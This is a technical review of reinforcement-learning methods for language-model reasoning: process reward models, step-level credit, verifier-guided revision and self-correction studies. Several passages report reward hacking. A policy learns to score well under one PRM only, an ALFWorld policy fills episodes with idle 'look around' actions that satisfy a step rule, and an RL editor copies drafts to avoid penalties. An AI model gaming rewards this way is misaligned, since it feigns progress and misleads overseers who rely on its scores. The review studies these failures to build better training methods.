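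*VeriGate* reports relative gains over GRPO that average about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On one test, accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which counts as a gain of nearly 50%. Average accuracy across the six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger.

The experiments with the smaller policy also make it possible to separate the gate from the step-level credit:

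| Training signal | Average accuracy, six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One PRM score per solution, no gate | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per solution, with gate | 26.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, no gate | 21.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate matters far more than the division into steps. Without the gate, both uses of the PRM did worse than no PRM. Step-level credit beat a single score per solution by about one point when the gate was used.

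The ungated, one-score policy also learned to score well under one particular PRM. It averaged 0.51 under the PRM that had trained it and 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 in the same test, so its scores carried over better to a second PRM. Neither policy had learned to solve these problems, with 1.7% of the ungated policy's answers right and 1.6% of VeriGate's.

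VeriGate proves that its advantages stay the same if the policy finds a trick that shifts or rescales every credit in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover a trick that lengthens only some rollouts, and VeriGate still adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. If the PRM gives 0.9 to every step in a group of four-step solutions, the sums are 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. Their average is 2.25, so the first two steps get positive credit and the last two get negative credit, although the PRM scored all four equally. Summing did raise accuracy in VeriGate's own tests, perhaps because the gate limits the harm.

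### Checking steps with rules

A program can replace the learned PRM when the steps follow strict rules. Lean, a proof assistant, checks each command in a formal proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) turns these checks into rewards and treats every command from the first error onwards as wrong, because the later commands build on an invalid proof state. Uesato and colleagues used the same labelling rule, but with human markers instead of an exact checker.

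Rules can also check steps outside mathematics. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) train models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies. Published guidelines set the criteria and the order of the decisions, so a program can check each decision. Their models scored up to 6.5% higher in F1 than models trained only on a check of the final label, and their step-level decisions agreed better with their final labels.

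Scoring steps with a rule avoids the PRM's errors of judgment, but a policy can still exploit whatever the rule fails to cover. This happened in an experiment with ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The rule gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. The policy soon replaced such steps with looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects, which satisfied the rule but did nothing for the task. After 60 iterations, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, while a policy trained with plain GRPO completed 37.1%. This was a single run, but the cause is clear from the actions the policy chose.

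### Asking a general model about each step

That experiment was a control for DM-PRM, a method from November 2026. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They show it the log of an episode and ask, for each step, whether the step made progress towards completing the task. Nobody labels steps or trains a PRM. If the answer for step *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>*, the step's credit is

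$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. Training adds a multiple of *c<sub>k</sub>* to the ordinary advantage for that step's tokens only. Even when all the rollouts fail, the credit still separates a step that opens the fridge from one that does nothing. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, 9 of the 16 groups contained no success.

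With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones, averaged over three training runs. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The API calls for the scores cost less than $20 per run.

The question carried over easily to WebShop, but the formula's baseline had to change. An untrained policy usually buys the wrong product, so "buy" scores low on average and "search" scores high. When the baseline was a single average over all steps, the policy learned to browse more and buy less. The team fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, one purchase with another.

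The scoring model's input also includes whether the episode succeeded. That is fair in training, where the outcome is available anyway, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model could judge steps without it. The scoring model is closed and its training data are unknown, and all the runs used one small policy on two simulated tasks. The experiment is worth repeating on mathematical solutions, where an error is often harder to detect than a repeated visit to the same cupboard.

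### Confirming a judge's guess with rollouts

ProVer, from September 2026, uses a judge model only to decide where to look. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to groups in which some rollouts succeed but fewer than half:

1. A judge compares a successful rollout with the failed ones and picks out a short stretch that may have made the difference.
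2. A program restores the situation before and after that stretch, and the policy continues eight times from each.
3. The difference between the two success rates estimates the value of the stretch.
4. If the difference is positive, training adds it to the advantage of the tokens in the stretch. Otherwise, nothing changes.

Suppose the judge picks the step "tax is 10% of 60" from a correct solution to the coat problem. If six of the eight continuations that start before the step succeed, and all eight that start after it succeed, the step gets a bonus of 0.25. If the judge had picked a harmless remark instead, the expected difference between the two success rates would be zero.

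Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 policies on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions, and compared ProVer with several controls:

| Method | Average, 2B policy | Average, 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Judge's labels used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer with randomly chosen stretches | not reported | 59.7 |
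| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The controls are unusually good. Extra rollouts alone didn't help, and neither did testing random stretches, so the gain depends on how well the judge chooses which stretches to test. On the search questions, rollouts confirmed 62.5% of the judge's proposals, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. Checking the judge's proposals also worked better than using its labels directly.

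However, comparing sets of only eight continuations is a noisy test. If a stretch makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time, the second set will still do better than the first about 40% of the time. Since ProVer ignores negative differences, chance losses don't offset these chance gains. The reported spread comes from three evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary across training runs. ProVer also needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help on problems where every rollout fails. VeriGate and DM-PRM were designed partly for those problems.

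### Does step-level supervision provide more information?

All these methods assume that a policy learns poorly from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision need not require much more data than process supervision.

Their argument starts with a fixed set of solutions, each with only a total reward *R*. They fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the one whose sums come closest to the totals:

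$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_h r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

If otherwise similar coat solutions get 0 when they contain "10% of 80" and 1 when they contain "10% of 60", the fit can assign the difference to the tax step. The fitted function then serves as a PRM. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of how well a policy π does, *J<sub>r̂</sub>*(π), differs from the true value *J*(π) by no more than a constant times

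$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

*H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of solutions, and |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions. *C*<sub>sa</sub> measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often π takes that step from that state and how often the policy that generated the data did. Surprisingly, it is enough to cover individual steps rather than whole solutions, for which the ratio can be exponentially larger.

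The theorem has three main assumptions. The solutions must be independent samples from one policy. The true step rewards must be among the candidates and add up to the outcome. Finally, *C*<sub>sa</sub> must be reasonably small, since a step that never appears in the data makes it infinite.

The last assumption is strong for language models. In Jia and colleagues' general setting, many routes can lead to the same state, as in a board game. For a written solution, the state is usually the whole prefix, so the state at the last step includes every earlier step. Step coverage is then no easier to get than coverage of whole solutions. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between the two still holds, but the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for either. Because the bound includes a factor of *H*<sup>3/2</sup>, solutions ten times as long could need a thousand times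 as much data for the same precision.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. GRPO, for example, compares a few rollouts of one problem at a time instead of fitting step rewards across a large dataset. Step scores can make up for that weakness even if the outcomes contain enough information in principle. Outcome rewards also miss errors that cancel out, as in the earlier coat draft, and more outcome data wouldn't reveal them.

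Jia and colleagues also prove that the progress measured by any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while success probabilities may not. This is consistent with the finding of Setlur and colleagues that most provers are of little use. Rewarding progress doesn't change which policy is best, whichever prover is used, but a prover that measures almost the same progress at every step gives little help in reaching that policy.

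### A penalty doesn't supply the right step

A penalty only makes the faulty step less probable, however accurate the score. Suppose that after "80 − 20 = 60" the policy writes "tax is 10% of 80" with probability 0.60, "tax is 10% of 20" with probability 0.35, and the correct "tax is 10% of 60" with probability 0.05. Training penalises the first until its probability is 0.30. If the other two keep their relative odds, the correct step rises to only about 0.09, while "10% of 20" rises to about 0.61, so the policy now makes that mistake most of the time.

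To learn the correct step, the policy has to write it and receive a good score for it. If each rollout has a 0.05 probability of containing the step, about a third of groups of eight rollouts will include it. If the policy never writes it, accurate step scores can rule out one wrong tax calculation after another without ever leading to the right one. A comment such as "the tax applies to the reduced price" could lead the policy to the right calculation immediately, if it can use the comment.

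## Why is having a correct verdict different from being able to use it?

A policy that has been told what is wrong with the coat draft still has to fix it. An edit depends on a chain of abilities, and it can fail at any link:

- deciding that the draft is wrong;
- locating the fault, in step 3;
- writing a better step, "tax is 10% of 60, which is 6";
- carrying the change through, so that step 4 adds 60 and 6;
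- leaving sound work alone, which means steps 1 and 2 here and the whole of any draft that was already right.

A perfect PRM would handle the first two links, but the rest would depend on the policy. The PRM would also protect correct drafts, as long as the policy revised only when the PRM flagged an error.

### How revision changes accuracy

Suppose a fraction *a* of a policy's first drafts are correct. A verifier flags a fraction *f* of the correct drafts and *d* of the wrong ones, and the policy revises only the flagged drafts. Revision breaks a fraction *h* of the flagged correct drafts (the harm rate) and corrects a fraction *c* of the flagged wrong ones (the repair rate).

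A right draft becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the revision spoils it, so it stays right with probability 1 − *fh*. A wrong draft becomes right only if the verifier flags it and the revision repairs it, which has probability *dc*. The final accuracy is therefore

$$a(1 - fh) + (1 - a)\,dc$$

Suppose a verifier flags half of the wrong drafts and a tenth of the right ones, and that when the policy revises drafts, it corrects 40% of the wrong ones and makes 30% of the right ones wrong.

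| First-draft accuracy | Right drafts that stay right | Wrong drafts repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.582 | 0.080 | 0.662 |
| 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.020 | 0.893 |

The same verdicts and the same editing skill help the weaker policy and hurt the stronger one. The stronger policy has few wrong drafts to repair and many right ones to spoil. Revision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{dc}{fh} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

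In this example the left side is about 6.7, so revision helps a policy that starts below 87% accuracy and hurts one that starts above it. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the right side grows quickly, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that makes more than one in 19 correct drafts wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every incorrect one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

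A strong policy therefore needs a verifier that rarely raises false alarms. If *f* falls from 0.10 to 0.05 in the second row, final accuracy rises to about 0.907, and revision becomes worthwhile. The earlier PRM, which located 11 faulty drafts and wrongly flagged 14 sound ones, is a harder case. Counting only those drafts, to break even the policy would have to repair faulty drafts at about 1.3 times the rate at which it spoiled sound ones.

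The formula is exact for any set of problems, but the rates in it can change with the model, the prompt and the feedback. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Outside help can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy if the helper is worse at the task than the model.

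### Revising without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model for an answer, had it review that answer, and then had it answer again using the review. In another version, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as one was right.

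| Model and test | First answer | After one unaided revision | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key sets *f* to 0 and *d* to 1, so the policy can't spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models' main problem was judging whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-4 first got nine of 200 GSM8K problems wrong. Reitich calculates that one round of unaided revision must have spoiled at least eight right answers, and that revision with the key must have fixed exactly four of the nine wrong ones, leaving five uncorrected despite perfect verdicts.

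CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so the verdict "wrong" also rules out an option, and some of the gain there may come from guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) calculates that on a test with four options, a model that drops its first answer and guesses among the other three would fix a third of its errors. When five models were told whether their first answer was right, they scored only 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reviewed their answers unaided.

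Unaided revision helps some models and hurts others, depending on how many right answers they keep and how many wrong ones they fix. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for eleven models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3.2% of its right answers but fixed only 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Even if it had fixed errors at Llama3-8B's rate, its accuracy would have stayed about the same, because only 6.4% of its first answers were wrong.

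Changing the prompt mostly raised either the repair rate or the share of right answers kept, and lowered the other. Averaged over three tests, a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to find fault raised its repair rate from 29.3% to 48.7% but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 90.9% to 67.8%.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, and it is no longer true that models cannot do so. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. A model can check such a solution line by line, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 100%.

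Results were less consistent on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of them and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%, so its accuracy barely changed. Only 35% of its first answers were right, which means it lost more than a third of its right answers and corrected about a fifth of its wrong ones. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from trying again.

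### Finding an error and correcting it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tried to separate finding an error from correcting it by giving models the error's location. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. GPT-4, the best model they tested, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time.

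They then used the true locations to rewind the solutions:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution, always choosing the most probable token.
2. If the solution contains a mistake, a program cuts it off just before the faulty step.
3. PaLM 2 samples up to eight replacements for that step, and the program keeps one that differs from the original.
4. PaLM 2 writes the rest of the solution from there.

As a control, they did the same from randomly chosen locations.

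| Task | Right answers lost, true location | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Right answers lost, random location | Wrong answers repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.1% | 23.5% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 6.7% | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 11.4% | 36.9% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
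| Closing brackets | 6.8% | 18.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% |

Rewinding to the true location of the mistake repaired more wrong answers than random rewinding on every task, although random rewinding achieved between 29% and 59% of those repairs. Using the true location still lost some right answers, because a solution can contain a mistake and reach the right answer anyway, and rewriting it can produce a wrong one. These losses are rough estimates, since most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers.

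Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on object tracking, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. In practice, the more accurate model might also make fewer hidden mistakes in its correct answers, which would make the drop smaller.

The full title adds that models can correct errors "given the error location". That overstates the result, because PaLM 2 never received the location. Its prompt contained only the steps before the mistake, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 could often write a better step when a program forced it to write a different one. It doesn't test whether the model could read "step 3 is wrong" next to its draft and repair the draft.

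*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested that more directly on grade-school problems, but with weaker information. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more than it recognised, 29.1% compared with 10.1%. However, the detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model could do well on it by calling everything wrong.

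Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, using locations the models had guessed themselves. These hints cut GPT-3.5's correction rate to 15.5% and Claude's to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li writes that hints hurt every model. The other two may have done worse because the locations were wrong or because the old solution was in view.

A model may also be able to correct an error but never try. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes models that leave errors in their own text but correct them in text from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap on average. "Wait" doesn't show where the error is or how to fix it, so these models must already have been able to make many of the corrections.

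### When the feedback explains the mistake

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models much more informative feedback than the location of an error. Their solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Whenever a solver got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini read the attempt alongside the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It then explained what was wrong and how to proceed, and a filter masked the final answer. The solver could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback when it tried again, for up to ten rounds.

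The ceiling for these results is the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. It is below 100% where the feedback was faulty. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024 problems, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25% below the ceiling, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they finished 3 to 8% below it.

Better feedback did help. With explanations, Llama 4 Scout solved ten more of the 30 AIME problems than with feedback that only marked its answer as wrong, a gain of 33.3 percentage points. The solvers therefore used much of the feedback, but not all of it.

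The shortfall on GPQA is odd because each question has only four options. A solver that crossed off every option marked wrong would reach the right one by its fourth try. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers on multiple-choice tests often returned to the same one or two options instead. Crossing off options requires no scientific knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain this repetition.

They tested several explanations for this resistance:

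- **Overconfidence:** the probability a solver gave to its first answer didn't predict how much it improved.
- **Familiarity:** solvers were no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views.
- **Length of reasoning:** problems that needed more steps weren't clearly more prone to resistance.
- **Stubborn questions:** different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain it.

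Making the sampling more random in each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. These tests rule out some simple causes, but the actual cause is still unknown.

A classifier model attributed 62.8% to 100% of Claude's remaining failures to resistance, depending on the test. That label covers both a solver that ignores good feedback and one that tries to follow it but can't do the mathematics. Some resistance may be reasonable. In one example, Llama 4 Scout keeps "wheat" as its answer for the crop that began the Green Revolution after feedback hints at another crop. Norman Borlaug's early work on wheat makes that answer defensible.

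Because the solvers revised only wrong answers, the experiment says nothing about harm to right ones.

### A more favourable result from 2026

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models resolve most errors when users point them out. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. For example, it removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so the instruction deleted every user. Gemini 3 Flash or the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answer, with or without simulated user feedback on how to fix it.

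With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 95.6% of the planted errors, up from 86.3% without it, and Qwen3-8B resolved 77.9%, up from 42.7%. On real conversations, where the feedback came from users, Gemini improved from 70% to 89% and Qwen from 26% to 53%. A judge model decided whether each revision had resolved the problem. It agreed well with human markers on the planted errors but poorly on the real conversations, so the figures for real conversations are much less certain.

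The team also tried less detailed feedback on the planted errors. Qwen's baseline is higher in this comparison than in the main one.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For Qwen, almost half of the total improvement came only when the feedback included the fix. A PRM gives at most the location of an error, so its feedback is closer to the middle rows of the table.

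Differences in the task probably explain much of the contrast with *Feedback Friction*. A planted error is in an answer that a strong model had otherwise got right, and fixing it may take only a few words. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* had to repair their own failed attempts, sometimes by finding an entirely different approach. The feedback they received also left out the final answer, while the fullest feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study included the correction.

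The two studies also measure success differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compare revision with and without feedback, while Jiang and colleagues compare revision with feedback to a ceiling. Both found that feedback produced large gains but left some errors. Qwen3-8B failed to fix about a fifth of the planted errors even when told how. Nobody has varied the source of the error, the difficulty and the detail of the feedback one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

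A judge can also miss a successful repair. In cases where Gemini fixed the planted error only when given feedback, a stronger Gemini model preferred the fixed answer to the unfixed one 54.6% of the time. A system that used such a judge to decide which edits to accept would reject many good ones.

### Which link limits which models

Difficulty finding errors seriously limited how well 2023 models could correct their work on reasoning tasks. Revising with an answer key raised their accuracy, while revising without help lowered it. They also fixed more errors when given the true location of the error than when given a random one. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, so a model revising its work no longer has to rely on its own judgment to find errors.

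Leaving correct work alone matters most when a strong policy edits its solutions to problems it usually solves. It has few errors to fix, so breaking even a small share of its correct solutions can cancel the gains. Easily checked tasks are an exception, because the policy can test an answer before deciding whether to change it.

Small models, and larger ones on very hard problems, more often fail to write the better step. In *Feedback Friction*, for example, both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying ordinary five-digit numbers when given feedback. When the task applied the rules of base 16 instead, no model got above 20%, even with detailed feedback. The feedback for this task was less reliable, which lowered the highest achievable score, but the models scored below even that.

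None of these studies separately measured the remaining skill, carrying a change through to later steps. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite everything after the replaced step, so a failure could come from the new step or from a later one. The planted errors often needed only a local fix.

A PRM's flag, like rewinding, should therefore help most when the policy can write the correct step but overlooked its mistake. A policy that has learned the wrong tax rule needs an explanation or further training, and the results with Qwen3-8B suggest that even an explanation sometimes fails.

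## Can a policy be trained to edit while a verifier tells it where the error is?

None of those experiments trained the model that did the revising. Such training is easy to set up. The policy gets the coat problem, the draft that ends in 68, and a flag on step 3, and is trained through reward or imitation to produce a revision that ends in 66. With enough examples, the policy might learn how much of a draft to keep, what to replace, and how to carry the change through to later steps.

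### Imitating corrected drafts

*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trained a small language model to write equations for math word problems using a critic's comments. The model is given the problem, its faulty draft and a comment, and learns to produce the right equation. The comment gives the type of error and often its position, such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". In training, the comments come from comparing the draft with the right equation, so they are always accurate. At test time, a learned critic writes the comments and can be wrong.

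The results are for SVAMP, a set of short word problems:

| Set-up | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no critic | 34.1% |
| Critic in training only | 39.8% |
| Critic in training, learned critic at test | 47.2% |
| Critic in training, perfect critic at test | 66.0% |

Switching off the learned critic at test time lowered the score by 7.4 points, so the model was using the comments. The 66.0% with the perfect critic is less impressive than it looks, because that critic could comment for three rounds and the learned critic for only one. If an equation has a single operator, three accurate comments that the operator is wrong leave only one of the four arithmetic operations to try.

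How much the model relied on comments depended on their quality in training. When more than 75% of the training comments were random, it learned to ignore them, so even perfect comments at test time gave no extra benefit. A model trained on perfect comments relied on them too much, and its accuracy fell sharply when more than half of the test comments were random. Random comments in training did no clear harm as long as they made up less than half of the total. This is encouraging for training with a PRM, whose flags are often wrong.

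### When to edit, where to start and what to write

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses separate models to decide whether a draft needs editing, locate its first error, and rewrite it. The drafts come from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on their own solutions that reached the right answer.

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the draft and the edited versions, and the program returns whichever scores highest, so it keeps the draft if no edit scores higher.

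The ORM is less suited to locating errors, because it may give a division problem a low score before the first step if the policy usually fails at division. Havrilla and colleagues therefore trained a stepwise version, the SORM, on any-success labels from eight continuations per prefix. They also used a simple text search to discard successful continuations that never used the results of earlier steps, which removes many of the false positives that self-correction causes. In the coat example, a continuation that recovers from the tax slip does not use the 8 from step 3, so it no longer counts as a success for that step. The labels were right on 94% of the 257 steps that the team marked by hand.

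For the 13-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, the SORM classified 81% of steps correctly and the ORM 73%. The test labels came from the same sampling procedure as the SORM's training labels, which may favour the SORM. The ORM judged 85% of whole solutions correctly, compared with 80% for the SORM, so the system uses each model for the task it does better.

The SORM's training data also provides examples of edits. For the coat problem, the procedure would be:

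1. Take a failed solution and find the first step labelled 0, which is step 3.
2. Go back to the prefix that ends with step 2. It has a label of 1, so at least one continuation from there reached 66.
3. Insert a marker before step 3 in the failed solution. The problem and this marked draft are the editor's input.
4. Use steps 1 and 2 plus the successful continuation as the text the editor should write.

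The failed and successful solutions are identical up to the marker, so the editor learns to keep everything before the marker and rewrite the rest. Havrilla and colleagues call this a local edit. For a global edit, they pair any wrong solution with any right solution to the same problem and put the marker at the start, where it doesn't show where the error is. They train one model on both kinds of example, and the marker's position determines which edit it makes. This model is separate from the policy that wrote the drafts, so the policy doesn't learn to edit.

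The repair rates below are for wrong drafts only:

| Edit | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 20.3% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Local, error located by the ORM | 18.2% | 26.2% | 9.0% | 22.9% |
| Local, error located by the SORM | 21.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 23.7% |
| Global or SORM-located, if either succeeds | 28.0% | 41.2% | 19.0% | 37.0% |

Havrilla and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that global and local edits fix largely different problems. For the 13-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, the two repair rates add up to 56.4%, but together the edits fixed only 41.2% of wrong drafts. Both kinds of edit therefore fixed the same 15.2%, more than half of what each fixed on its own. The edits complement each other, though some of the extra repairs may come from having a second try.

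When the ORM chose among the draft, the global edit and the local edit, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 65%. It would have reached about 72% if the ORM had always chosen a correct answer when there was one. Without the ORM, editing every draft raised accuracy very little, and for the smaller policy on GSM8K, global edits lowered it.

The study also compared editing with extra sampling, which many others don't do. On GSM8K, accuracy was around 8 points higher when the same ORM chose among the draft and its two edits than when it chose among three fresh solutions, so the gain from editing there didn't come only from having more candidates. On SVAMP, the fresh solutions were much more competitive.

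### Reinforcement learning with a flag on the error

An editor trained by imitation sees only corrections that sampling has already found. Reinforcement learning could let it find new ones, but this failed when Havrilla and colleagues tried it. They gave their 7-billion-parameter editor a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong draft, −1 for spoiling a right one and 0 otherwise. The editor learned to copy the draft, which never earns a negative reward, and accuracy stayed at 36%, compared with 39% for imitation. Removing the penalty didn't stop the copying.

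That editor had to decide for itself whether each draft was wrong. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, instead supply an error location and an explanation throughout training. Their study, from July 2026, covers four language models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. They first fine-tune each model on 2,494 worked physics solutions, then repeat the following:

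1. The policy writes a solution.
2. GPT-4o compares it with the true solution and reports the first wrong step, the type of error and an explanation.
3. The system writes feedback to match the error. For a misread problem, it tells the policy to reread the question. For a wrong physical law, it supplies relevant formulas, and for a calculation error, the output of code that does the calculation.
4. The policy writes a revision, with the problem, the draft and the feedback in its prompt.
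5. GPT-4o finds the first error in the revision, and the policy receives a reward.

If the first error is at step *e* of *n*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e}{n+1}$$

A revision with no error earns 1. The reward therefore gives partial credit for getting further before going wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of physics questions. The fine-tuning baseline imitates the worked solutions, and DPO trains on pairs of solutions, one correct and one deliberately corrupted.

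| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 32.5% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Prompting with retrieved formulas | 41.1% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5% | 41.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 52.1% |
| Training with feedback | 53.9% | 58.5% | 64.4% | 61.5% |

The method had the highest average for every model. It beat ordinary prompting by 11 to 21 points and retrieval, the strongest baseline, by 5 to 13 points. The abstract gives gains of 17–20% and 10–16%, which don't match these averages. Each result comes from a single training run.

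On PhysicsQA, one of the harder sets, human markers also classified the errors in wrong answers. Compared with ordinary prompting, the share with a calculation error fell for three of the four models, most sharply for Phi, from 56.9% to 23.5%. The share with a conceptual error stayed above 42% for every model and rose for Qwen and Phi. Because there were fewer wrong answers overall, a larger share doesn't always mean more errors. If the shares apply to all wrong answers, Phi's conceptual errors fell from about 34% of all questions to 27%, while Qwen's rose from 27% to 33%. Evidently, a small model can still misapply the right formula when it is given one.

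### First attempts or revisions?

These scores seem to measure first attempts rather than editing. Jaiswal and colleagues use the verifier only during training, so at test time the policy has no flagged draft to revise. They didn't log how accuracy changed between draft and revision during training, so the study can't show whether the policies became better editors.

The training objective makes the rise in first-attempt accuracy somewhat puzzling. With *y*₁ for the draft, *p* for the feedback and *y*₂ for the revision, training minimises

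$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1, p) - \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\big]\, r_2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The last term penalises the policy when its first attempts move away from those of the warm-up model. No other term acts directly on first attempts, so any improvement in them must come from training on revisions. This is possible because the same weights produce both, but multi-turn training can also leave first attempts little improved.

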